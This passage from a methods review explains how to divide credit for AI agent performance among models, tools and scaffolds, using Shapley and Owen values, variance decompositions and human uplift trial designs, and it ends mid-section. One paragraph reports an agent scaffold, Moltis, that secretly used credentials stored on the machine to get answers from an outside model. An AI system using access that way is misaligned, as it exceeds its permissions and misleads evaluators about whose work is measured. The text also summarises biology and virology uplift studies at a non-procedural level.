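Yang and colleagues publish all 16 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on algebra problems. The agent solved 21.6% of the problems with Llama in every role and 84.4% with Claude in every role. The table gives the gain from each upgrade in percentage points.

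| Upgraded role | When upgraded alone | When upgraded last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| **Reasoning** | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| **Reflection** | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| **Planning** | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | 50.4 | 73.2 | 62.8 |

The upgrades are complements overall, since they add more together than separately. Better planning was useless or worse while Llama carried out the plan, but it helped when Claude filled the other roles. (The paper says that upgrading planning alone "improves" performance, although its own chart has the score falling to 18.4%.)

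All four shares belong to Claude. They add up to 62.8 points, the gain from replacing Llama with Claude in every role, and the Shapley values divide that gain among the roles. They don't divide credit between Claude and its tools, which stayed the same in every cell.

Which role matters most varies by task. Action contributed most of the gain in mathematics and theorem proving, where a solution has to be in exactly the right form. In operating-system tasks, upgrading reasoning to Claude accounted for 46 of the about 60 points gained. Reflection had small Shapley values in nearly all tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that success rates may not capture the quality of reflection, and that reflection struggles to find the causes of errors without guidance from a stronger model.

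Yang and colleagues also tested nine models and built a mixed agent for each domain, choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each role. The mixed agents beat the best single model by 1.5 to 5.8 points in four domains and tied it in two. In mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, lower than the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B scored alone. A likely reason is that they measured each model's value in agents containing only that model and Llama, not the other models in the mix.

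The values also depend on the default model. When the researchers replaced Llama with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the default on robot coordination tasks, the values changed in size, but about 85% of the pairwise rankings between models stayed the same. A model's rank within a role is therefore fairly stable, but any report of the points credited to it needs to name the default model.

### AgentSHAP and the choice of score

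Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, estimates how much each tool mattered to an agent's answer to a single question. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent answers the question with all n tools, and this answer becomes the reference.
2. It answers again n times, each time with one tool missing.
3. It answers with a random selection of other tool sets. The researcher chooses what fraction to test.
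4. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The score v(A) is the similarity between the embedding of the answer with tools A and that of the reference.
5. The program estimates Shapley values from these scores.

With eight tools and a fraction of one half, this takes about 130 answers instead of 256. Horovicz tested it with GPT-4o-mini on API-Bank, a benchmark of questions with working tools. When the agent also had four irrelevant tools, the tool needed for the question received an average value of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven questions.

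The score measures whether a tool changed the answer, not whether it improved it. If a faulty calculator turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer becomes the reference and the calculator gets a high value. The full set of tools always scores 1 because its answer is the reference, so the tools share credit for wrong answers as well as right ones. An uplift study therefore has to use task success as the score.

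The same problem affects Horovicz's check of the method. Removing the highest-valued tool lowered "quality" by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-valued one lowered it by 0.05. But quality again means similarity to the original answer, and the values already include the effect of removing each tool. The check confirms that the program ranks tools by how much they change answers. This ranking is useful for finding tools that an agent ignores.

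Even among scores that measure quality, a model's contribution can be positive on one and negative on another. Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind the agents in MDTeamGPT, a simulated team of medical consultants. Using a different model in the Specialist role slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on medical ethics questions by 0.06.

### Sampling orders

The number of cells doubles with each added component, so researchers have to estimate the shares for larger systems. A common method is to draw random orders, add the components one by one in each order, and average the gain from each component. With ten components, 50 random orders need at most 452 cells, compared with 1,024 for the full table. The gains within each order add up to the total gain, so the estimated shares do too, as long as researchers save each cell's score and reuse it.

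The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the Lean table, the gain from feedback has a standard deviation of 7.1 points across the six orders. Ten orders drawn at random would give its Shapley value a standard error of 2.3 points, and halving that would take 40 orders. One order would be enough if a component always added the same amount. Sampling makes little sense with three tools, but the example shows why large interactions need many orders.

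Sampling tool sets at random, as AgentSHAP does, is less convenient because measuring what a tool adds requires the score of the same set with and without it, and a random draw may include only one of the two. Horovicz reports that repeated estimates were very similar, with an average similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. However, that test used only three tools, so the program had sampled most of the eight possible sets. The result is weak evidence of how large the error would be with eight or more tools.

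*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer scores when a prompt's parts come in a sequence. It switches only a few neighbouring parts (the "window") on and off at a time and keeps the rest on. With ten parts and a window of three, this takes at most 64 scores. The shares may not add up to the total, and two equivalent parts can get different shares. Tools have no natural sequence, so their shares would also depend on the order in which the researchers list them.

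Most methods for estimating Shapley values come from fields in which computing one more score takes little compute. *SkillShapley* (2026), which assigns credit to individual steps in an agent's written instructions, notes that this is not true of running agents. A single cell may need hundreds of long runs. With four or five components, running the full table is usually better than sampling it, because the same data also give every simple effect and interaction.

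### Random model output

Sampling error comes from leaving out some of the orders. A separate error arises because the same model with the same tools can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Naudot and colleagues show that this can break the efficiency axiom. The calculation uses the score v(A) several times, with a plus sign when a component has just been added to reach A and a minus sign when one is about to be added to A. These terms cancel only if v(A) is the same each time. If the program reruns the model whenever it needs the score, the shares generally won't add up to the total gain.

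Researchers can fix this by scoring each combination once and reusing the result. This also reduces the number of scores from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is 16 instead of 64 for four components. But the shares then add up exactly to a total that is uncertain, and Naudot and colleagues warn that saved scores can make a model look more predictable than it is. Researchers should therefore run each combination many times, save the average and use it throughout.

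Shapley values are noisier than main effects from the same runs because they put more weight on a few cells. If every cell is equally noisy, the standard error of a Shapley value is 5% larger than that of a main effect with three components and 31% larger with five. The most influential cells are the empty setup, the full setup, and those with exactly one component on or exactly one off, so extra runs are most useful there. When every cell uses the same tasks, researchers can get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and recalculating the shares.

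### Choosing the players

The formula takes the list of players as given, and the list affects each player's share. The Lean study had three players and kept GPT-5.2 on throughout. If its researchers had counted GPT-5.2 as a fourth player and entered 0% for every set of tools without a model, the total to divide would have been 60.5 points.

| | Three tools as players | Three tools and GPT-5.2 as players |
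|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | not a player | 43.0 |
| **Feedback** | 32.5 | 14.9 |
| **Search** | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| **Translation** | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | 40.75 | 60.5 |

Feedback's share of the credit falls by more than half, although no run has changed. Feedback now adds nothing without GPT-5.2, so the model gets credit for half of the 41.5 points that feedback alone adds to its score. Any other model able to run the loop would also get credit for half of whatever feedback added to its score. Lu and colleagues warn that entering zeros for systems that cannot run mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system working. ShapleyFlow avoids the zeros by replacing the model instead of removing it.

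#### Splitting and merging

The tested model's credit depends on whether researchers count outside models separately or as one player. Suppose participants have the tested model and an outside chatbot. Either one alone raises success from 0% to 60%, and having both raises it no further, so each gets 30 points. If the researchers add a second, identical chatbot and count it separately, the three players get 20 points each. If they count the two chatbots as one player, the tested model gets 30 again.

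Splitting the tested model has the opposite effect. With one outside chatbot, listing the model's chat window and its coding assistant as separate players, each sufficient by itself, would give them 20 points each, or 40 in total instead of 30. Splitting a component also raises its total when the components are complements. If success requires both the model and a tool, each gets 30 points, but if the tool is listed as two necessary parts, the model's share falls to 20. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), which deals with the value of training data, calls this the "shell company attack" and proves that, under a condition on the scores, an owner can raise its total by dividing its data into smaller groups. Splitting changes nothing when the components don't interact.

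The Owen value limits this effect by fixing the groups in advance. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures, describes it as the Shapley value in two stages, first between groups and then within them. In the example with two chatbots, the tested model gets 30 points and the chatbots get 30 as a group, or 15 each. Dividing the outside models further would not change the tested model's share.

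The Owen value can also be calculated from the table of orders by keeping only those in which the members of each group appear together. If feedback and search form a group in the Lean study, the orders F, T, S and S, T, F are excluded. The remaining four give 32.3 points to feedback, 6.8 to search and 1.6 to translation. The group's total is 39.1 points, while its members' ordinary Shapley values add up to 39.6. As *groupShapley* (2021) points out, treating a group as one player is a different calculation from adding up its members' separate values.

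The Owen and Shapley values can differ much more when groups are unequal in size. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) grouped computational methods for finding new materials and divided credit among them. In all 16 comparisons of two unequal groups, members of the smaller group got more credit under the Owen value than under the Shapley value. The larger group lost up to 0.19 in total. With groups of two, two and three, the values differed by at most 0.02 per group. The paper recommends the Owen value when the groups are separate organisations that first agree on a split between them, and the Shapley value when the grouping should not affect the credit.

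Rankings are less sensitive than amounts to the choice of method. Lu and colleagues compared Shapley values, Owen values and Myerson values (which account for which agents can communicate) and found average rank correlations between 0.76 and 1. An evaluator who reports credit in points still has to choose the groups, preferably before seeing the scores.

If the aim is only to divide credit between the tested model and everything else, the evaluator can merge all the other components into one player. The model's share is then

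½ × [v({M}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v(N) − v(N without M)],

the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds to the full set of tools. This takes four cells however many tools there are, and the two effects inside the brackets are worth reporting separately.

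## Crossing models with scaffolds

An agent needs both a model and a scaffold to run, so researchers compare models and scaffolds by running every combination on the same tasks several times. This is a factorial design in which each factor has several settings, and it produces a grid of scores with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold.

A grid of five models and five scaffolds contains 50 comparisons between two models in the same scaffold, so researchers often summarise it by how much the scores vary and why. Wang and colleagues, in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

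score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε.

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is model m's average minus μ, and βₕ is scaffold h's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of the average for model m with scaffold h after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ. The last term, ε, is a single run's score minus the average for its model and scaffold together.

In this hypothetical grid, each pair has two runs.

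| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 65, 55 | 45, 35 | 50 |
| **Model B** | 35, 25 | 35, 25 | 30 |
| **Average** | 45 | 35 | 40 |

The model effects are +10 and −10, and the scaffold effects are +5 and −5. Adding the effects of model A and scaffold X to the overall average gives 40 + 10 + 5 = 55, but that pair averages 60, so its interaction is +5. The interactions of the other pairs are also 5 points in size. The difference of differences is 20, four times as large, because the interaction formula divides it equally among the four pairs. Every run is 5 points from its pair's average.

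Squaring each term and adding up over the eight runs gives 800 for the model, 200 for the scaffold, 200 for the interaction and 200 for run-to-run variation. The total is 1,400, which is the total squared distance of the scores from 40, so the shares are 57%, 14%, 14% and 14%. Because the terms are squared, the model's share is four times the scaffold's, even though changing the model moves the average only twice as far (20 points rather than 10).

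### Five models in five scaffolds

Besides the MH-Lab ablations described earlier, Wang and colleagues compared five complete scaffolds: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. They ran five open-weight models in each scaffold on all 107 medical tasks with three random seeds, for 8,025 runs. Each model had the same context window and one-hour limit in every scaffold. The scaffolds kept nearly all their original settings, so the scaffold effect includes the effects of their prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping.

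The researchers also traced each scaffold's network traffic before including it. They excluded a sixth scaffold, Moltis, because it used credentials stored on the machine to get its answers from an outside model. Without that check, they would have credited the outside model's work to the scaffold.

| | Clinical calculations | Patient histories | Data workflows | Browser tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
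| **Model** | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| **Scaffold** | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| **Interaction** | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| **Run to run** | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold accounts for about a quarter of the variance, but that figure includes the interaction between model and scaffold. Counting the interaction in the model's share instead would raise that share to 70% and reduce the scaffold's to 12%. Because the interaction comes from particular pairs of models and scaffolds, the four separate shares are more informative than either total.

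No scaffold was best for every model, and the best scaffold usually led the second best by a small margin. The 95% interval for that lead excluded zero in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. In both, the model was GPT-OSS-120B and the best scaffold was Claude Code. On browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.26 in Claude Code and at most 0.03 in any other scaffold.

On calculations and patient histories, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent answered. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between scaffolds, while answer rates differed by up to 0.54. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ran out of time in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in ZeroClaw.

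The scoring rule affects the scaffold's measured contribution. Wang and colleagues accepted answers from either the required file or the agent's final message. Counting only the file would have lowered one model's patient-history scores from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43 and changed the scaffolds' ranking.

### Why a variance share is not an uplift

A model share of 58% describes only differences among the models tested. It doesn't measure how much of the agent's ability comes from the model, because the grid has no cell without a model. The share also has no units, so halving every score in the hypothetical grid would leave the shares unchanged, even though model A's average lead over model B would fall from 20 points to 10.

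The choice of model can account for a large share of the variance while changing scores only slightly. On the clinical calculations, the model's share was 73%, but no pair scored above 0.16, so the models differed by only a few hundredths of a point on most comparisons. On patient histories, the model's share was only 47%, yet replacing GPT-OSS with Qwen raised the score by 0.32 in OpenClaw. The same replacement raised it by 0.06 in Claude Code. Like the shrinking gap among the Lean orchestrators, this is a difference between simple effects, which a single variance share cannot show.

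The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers enter. Wang and colleagues compare two variances:

- **Scaffold variance** is how much a model's score varies across scaffolds, averaged over the models.
- **Model variance** is how much the scores in one scaffold vary across models, averaged over the scaffolds.

The interaction is part of both, so their ratio is

(scaffold share + interaction share) / (model share + interaction share).

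For patient histories, the ratio is (25.4 + 14.4) / (47.4 + 14.4) = 0.64, so changing the model mattered more. But when Wang and colleagues left out two models, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, the ratio rose to 1.45, and changing the scaffold mattered more. The other three models' scores did not change. Leaving out the same two models raised the ratio for clinical calculations from 0.18 to 0.82.

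### A 28-point gap within one model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. Of these, 53 were Level 1 and 86 were the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. In the second, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries it out and a rater checks the answer. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools.

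The table gives the percentage of correct Level 2 attempts, calculated from Starace's published counts.

| | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

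Each scaffold has a different leading model. Opus has the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points between ReAct and the scaffold with a rater. Both results exclude attempts that ended because of a fault in how Anthropic's software handled web-fetch errors. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap for Opus is 14 points, and GPT-5.5 leads in the scaffold with a rater as well. The fault tended to occur after the agent's context had grown long enough to need trimming, so the excluded attempts may have been on harder questions, in which case 28 points is too high.

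The 28-point gap combines the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace had planned to give all the scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct kept its standard set, which had an interactive web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores in them were within about a point of each other.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then rejected the prediction largely because Opus had the biggest gap at Level 2. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, however, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model, and under 4 for Sonnet and Opus. Gemini's gap was 11 points, so the pattern isn't perfect, but the evidence against the prediction is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

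Splitting the variance of the GAIA table shows that a 28-point gap is consistent with the scaffold's 12% share in *MedicalHarness*. The GAIA shares are calculated from cell averages, so they have no separate component for run-to-run variation.

| Scores included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 15 cells** | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| **Without Haiku** | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| **Without ReAct** | 87% | 1% | 12% |

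The gap is the largest difference for any single model, while the share summarises every cell. Haiku scored far below the other models, so including it raises the models' share. Without Haiku, the models score similarly and the scaffold has the largest share. Removing ReAct, the scaffold with different tools, nearly eliminates the scaffold's average effect. The scaffold's share could therefore be reported as 1%, 13% or 54% from the same experiment, depending on which models and scaffolds are included.

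### Small components and unstable rankings

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller shares. Its main dataset has 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting each reasoning effort separately) and 13 scaffolds. The model accounts for about 3% of the variance, the scaffold for about 2% and the interaction between them for under 1%.

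These shares are small mainly because Hardy and colleagues divide the variance of individual passes and failures. Differences in task difficulty account for 33% of it, differences between benchmarks for 26% and unexplained variation for 24%. Wang and colleagues instead average over the tasks in each environment before dividing the variance, which removes task difficulty from the total. The model's 3% and 58% are shares of different totals, so they cannot be compared directly.

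A variance component below 1% can still matter. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the model–scaffold interaction has a standard deviation of 0.36 in log-odds. For an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task, a pairing one standard deviation better than expected raises that chance to about 59%. The estimated standard deviation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.61.

The interaction also limits how well a leaderboard can rank models. Hardy and colleagues measure this with a reliability score between 0 and 1, which is higher when a ranking is more likely to hold up with new tasks and scaffolds. If V stands for a variance, t for the number of tasks and s for the number of scaffolds, then

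reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)].

Task difficulty is missing from the formula because it affects all models alike when they attempt the same tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but not the third. If the model and the model–scaffold interaction have equal variances and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + ½) = 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has.

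Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability was higher for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, between 0.935 and 0.994, because the scaffold's effect then counts as part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. A leaderboard can therefore identify the best pair reliably even when it is poor at identifying the best model.

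The exact figures for models are uncertain. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark. Most benchmarks paired a general scaffold with one built for that benchmark, which may produce larger differences than two general scaffolds would. Hardy and colleagues could not determine whether models or scaffolds had the larger average effect.

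#### When the order of two models reverses

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of an unstable ranking in *When Agents Fail*. They crossed four models with four general-purpose scaffolds and ran every task four times. The table gives the average percentage solved on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software repair tasks.

| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
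| **DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview** | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| **MiniMax M3** | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| **Kimi K2.7** | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax adds 31 points in OpenCode and subtracts 6 in Codex CLI. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the 6-point loss would be about ±10 points, so MiniMax may not be worse in Codex CLI. The 36-point change in MiniMax's advantage between the two scaffolds is much more secure, with a margin of about ±14. The model, the scaffold and their interaction each account for about a third of the variance in these 16 averages.

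The scaffolds again differed in how often runs ended properly with something to score, but this does not explain every gap in scores. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office workflows lasting several simulated days, Kimi finished every run properly in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, it finished only 88% of its runs properly but scored 70. Kimi also scored 12 in Pi CLI, where in 40.5% of runs it planned an action in its reasoning and then produced neither the action nor any text. Those runs scored about as badly as the rest, so this was probably not the main cause of the low score.

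### Reporting pairs or fixing the scaffold

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting every score for a named pair of model and scaffold, and the answer rate if the task requires an answer. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless researchers disclose the scaffold. They want the disclosure to cover how the scaffold builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. Researchers who vary the scaffold would also report the variances, the interaction and the number of ranking reversals.

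Their argument rests on what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, the claim that on long tasks, scaffolds often cause as much variation as the choice among comparable frontier models, or more. In one of their examples, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code.

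The thesis depends largely on its restriction to comparable models. Such models have similar scores by definition, so even a moderate scaffold effect will exceed the variance between them, as it does in the GAIA table when Haiku is excluded. The thesis is still useful for leaderboards, where readers usually compare models with similar scores. It is of little use for assessing a model far ahead of the alternatives, which is the case that matters most for release decisions.

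The case for a standard scaffold is that it isolates the model. If two companies test their models in their own scaffolds, the difference between the published scores could come from the models or the scaffolds. A shared scaffold removes that ambiguity, makes results easier to reproduce and requires only one set of runs per model. The research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for software tasks.

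However, a standard scaffold suits some models better than others. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek would rank first if Codex CLI were the standard, but MiniMax would score 31 points higher than DeepSeek if OpenCode were. A standard scaffold can also understate what a model can do, since users can choose another. For a safety threshold that covers a model with its tools, the score in the strongest available scaffold is better evidence than the score in a standard one.

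Testing candidate scaffolds beforehand can reduce the problem. *When Agents Fail* compared each model's results in a scaffold with its best results in any of the four, counting only runs that ended properly. In OpenCode, each of the three models averaged 87% to 89% of its best result over six benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues used any two of the models to choose a scaffold for the third, they always chose OpenCode. It was the best scaffold for two of the models and 2.7 points below the best for the other. With only three models and four scaffolds, this is weak evidence that one scaffold will suit new models too.

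Running each model in both a shared scaffold and its own best one would measure two different things. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax beats DeepSeek by 31 points when both use OpenCode, which shows the effect of changing only the model in that scaffold. MiniMax leads by 27 points when each model uses its best scaffold, which shows the difference between two complete agents. Researchers should choose the best scaffold using tasks separate from those they report scores on, so that a lucky run does not inflate the result.

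## Arms for trials with human participants

Researchers can run an agent on the same tasks in every cell of a factorial grid, since each run starts with no memory of the others. People remember earlier tasks, and each extra arm requires more participants, so most human trials have only two arms. The choice of arms determines which claims about the tested model a trial can support.

### Five arms and the questions they answer

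Five arms would cover most of the questions in a release decision. The scores here are hypothetical and extend the earlier example, in which M is the tested model and O, a free model, is the only outside model.

| Arm | Components | Success |
|---|---|---|
| **Search only** | S | 30% |
| **Free model** | S, O | 47% |
| **Tested model** | S, M | 50% |
| **Bundle without the tested model** | S, C, O | 56% |
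| **Full bundle** | S, C, O, M | 60% |

Each question needs its own subtraction.

| Subtraction | Points | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested model − search only** | 20 | How much does the model help people who have no other AI? |
| **Tested model − free model** | 3 | How much better do people do with this model than with the free one? |
| **Full bundle − bundle without the tested model** | 4 | What does the model add for people who already have everything else? |
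| **Full bundle − search only** | 30 | How much do all the AI and tools add together? |
| **Bundle without the tested model − search only** | 26 | How much of that could people get without the tested model? |

A company needs the 20-point figure if its threshold uses a baseline that predates chatbots, as OpenAI's does, and the 4-point figure if its likely users already have the other tools.

Participants in the "tested model" and "free model" arms have one model each, while those with the full bundle have both. A second model can help even if it is no better than the first, because people can check one against the other. Conflicting answers can also slow them down. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the novices with LLMs expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

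Four of the arms form a 2×2 factorial design. All four include search, and the two factors are the tested model and the rest of the bundle (code execution and the free model). The tested model adds 20 points without the rest of the bundle and 4 with it, an interaction of −16. If the rest of the bundle counts as one player, the tested model's Shapley value is (20 + 4)/2 = 12 points.

Few teams can recruit enough participants for all five arms. With 110 participants, the median in the survey by Paskov and colleagues, each arm would have 22 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two arms would be about ±30 points when success rates are near 50%. It is usually better to run only the two arms whose difference matters for the decision and split all the participants between them.

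A free-model arm also lets researchers hide which of two models a participant has, by putting both behind the same chat window. They can't do this with a no-AI arm, because participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the interface in every arm anyway, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for the effect of a better model.

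Published reports often don't describe the arms clearly. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who described control groups that ranged from basic web search to other software or even human experts. One said that in the documents companies publish with their models, "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done". They suggested standard control conditions for common settings, and asked researchers to state which earlier technology the AI displaces. For a bundle, a clear report would list every component in each arm, including those both arms share.

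### Trials that offer several models

Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) for novices with several LLMs and a research agent. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio and average accuracy rose only about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The gain is about 12 percentage points.

To credit part of that gain to one model, such as OpenAI's o3, the researchers would have needed an arm with everything except o3. Comparing participants who chose o3 with those who didn't would not isolate its contribution, because people who pick different models may also differ in skill or in how hard their questions are.

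Models working without a person often beat the assisted novices. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.211 for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices sometimes relied on the models too little. A human trial therefore measures what a model adds when the trial's participants use it, which can be well below what the model can do.

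On one long virology task, novices with LLMs scored slightly lower than the control group (0.534 against 0.582). Both groups had received the key research paper, which probably provided much of the help that the models would have given. A faulty prompt and some model refusals also affected this task, so the reason for the lower score is uncertain.

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* made a similar comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone took the same four-hour class on using LLMs before randomisation, so the arms did not differ in this training.

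| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sequence of three tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| **Cell culture** | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |

Success rates were higher with LLMs on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit or a small harm, and neither could be attributed to one company's model.

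Participants in both arms could search the internet, but those with LLMs did so less. The measured difference between the arms is therefore what the models added minus whatever those participants lost by searching less. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, so the models did not replace everything people found on the web.

### Trials of one model

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested a single model, OpenAI's o1. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a standard experiment with harmless bacteria. Five had access to the internet. The other five also had o1 and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode. On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it finished. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and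 three without it had finished.

Experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, for instance by suggesting another prompt. Both groups therefore had search and expert help, and one group also had o1. If an expert supplied a missing step that o1 would have supplied, the measured contribution of o1 would be too small. The researchers warn that this help makes the control group's success rate an unreliable guide to what people can do alone.

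Anthropic used more arms in a trial described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a detailed virology protocol. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures, each serious enough to ruin the procedure.

| Arm | People or runs | Average critical failures |
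|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 10 people | 6.6 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 12 people | 4.3 |
| **Mythos Preview as an agent, no person** | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A fourth arm of six people had only the internet, and the Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than theirs. The Opus arm lets Anthropic estimate the new model's improvement over an earlier one, which was about 2.3 fewer failures. The system card says the Mythos arms used a version without the usual refusals. If the Opus group had the ordinary version, some of that difference could come from fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

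The agent runs differ from the human Mythos arm in two ways. Anthropic removed the person and gave the model more tools. Similar scores could mean the biologists added little, or the extra tools made up for their absence. An arm of biologists with the same extra tools would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic also lists an earlier trial in which people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The extra day or chance could explain the older model's better result, which is a good reason to test two models in the same trial.

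### Varying the model and search separately

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) came close to a factorial design for a model and a tool in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, an experiment on group research. They had 40 pairs of students investigate topics such as air pollution and Romantic music. Each pair had up to 20 minutes to research and discuss the topic in a group chat, and then each student wrote a report alone. Different chat tools offered a list of web results, answers from an LLM without search, or answers from an LLM with search. An AI grader scored each report from 1 to 7 for how much relevant detail it contained.

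| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| **Model off** | not tested | 4.48 |
| **Model on** | 4.21 | 4.24 |

Adding search to the model raised the score by 0.03, and adding the model to search lowered it by 0.24. If students with neither tool would have scored x, the interaction is

4.24 − 4.48 − 4.21 + x = x − 4.45.

The tools are therefore substitutes on this measure unless students could score above 4.45 from memory and discussion alone, nearly as high as they scored with search. Such a high score without the tools seems unlikely, but the differences are small and the paper does not report them as significant.

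The combined tool also rewrote students' queries and asked clarifying questions, which neither of the other two did. The researchers limited the length of its answers, and they partly attribute the less detailed reports to this limit, since students could copy more detail from web pages. The drop of 0.24 is therefore a poor estimate of what the model contributed. In a fourth condition, students used Google outside the chat and scored 4.56.

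*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared ChatGPT with Google among 20 students learning how the internet and the power grid work. Neither tool yet combined a model with search. The study had no arm with both tools, so it measured the effect of replacing search with the model, v({M}) − v({S}), rather than the effect of adding the model to search.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover trial, each participant works under more than one condition. In the simplest version, participants are randomly assigned to start with or without the model, and the two groups then swap. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between people from the estimate. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many participants as a trial with separate arms.

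*Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (2025) uses this layout to compare research summaries written by people and by LLMs. Readers get one of each, in random order, and don't know which is which. The layout works well here because reading one summary teaches readers little about the other. But using a chatbot for hours can teach people things that still help them once they no longer have it, an effect called carry-over.

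Suppose the model adds 20 points, practice adds 4 in the second week, and what people learned from the model adds another 8 if they then work without it.

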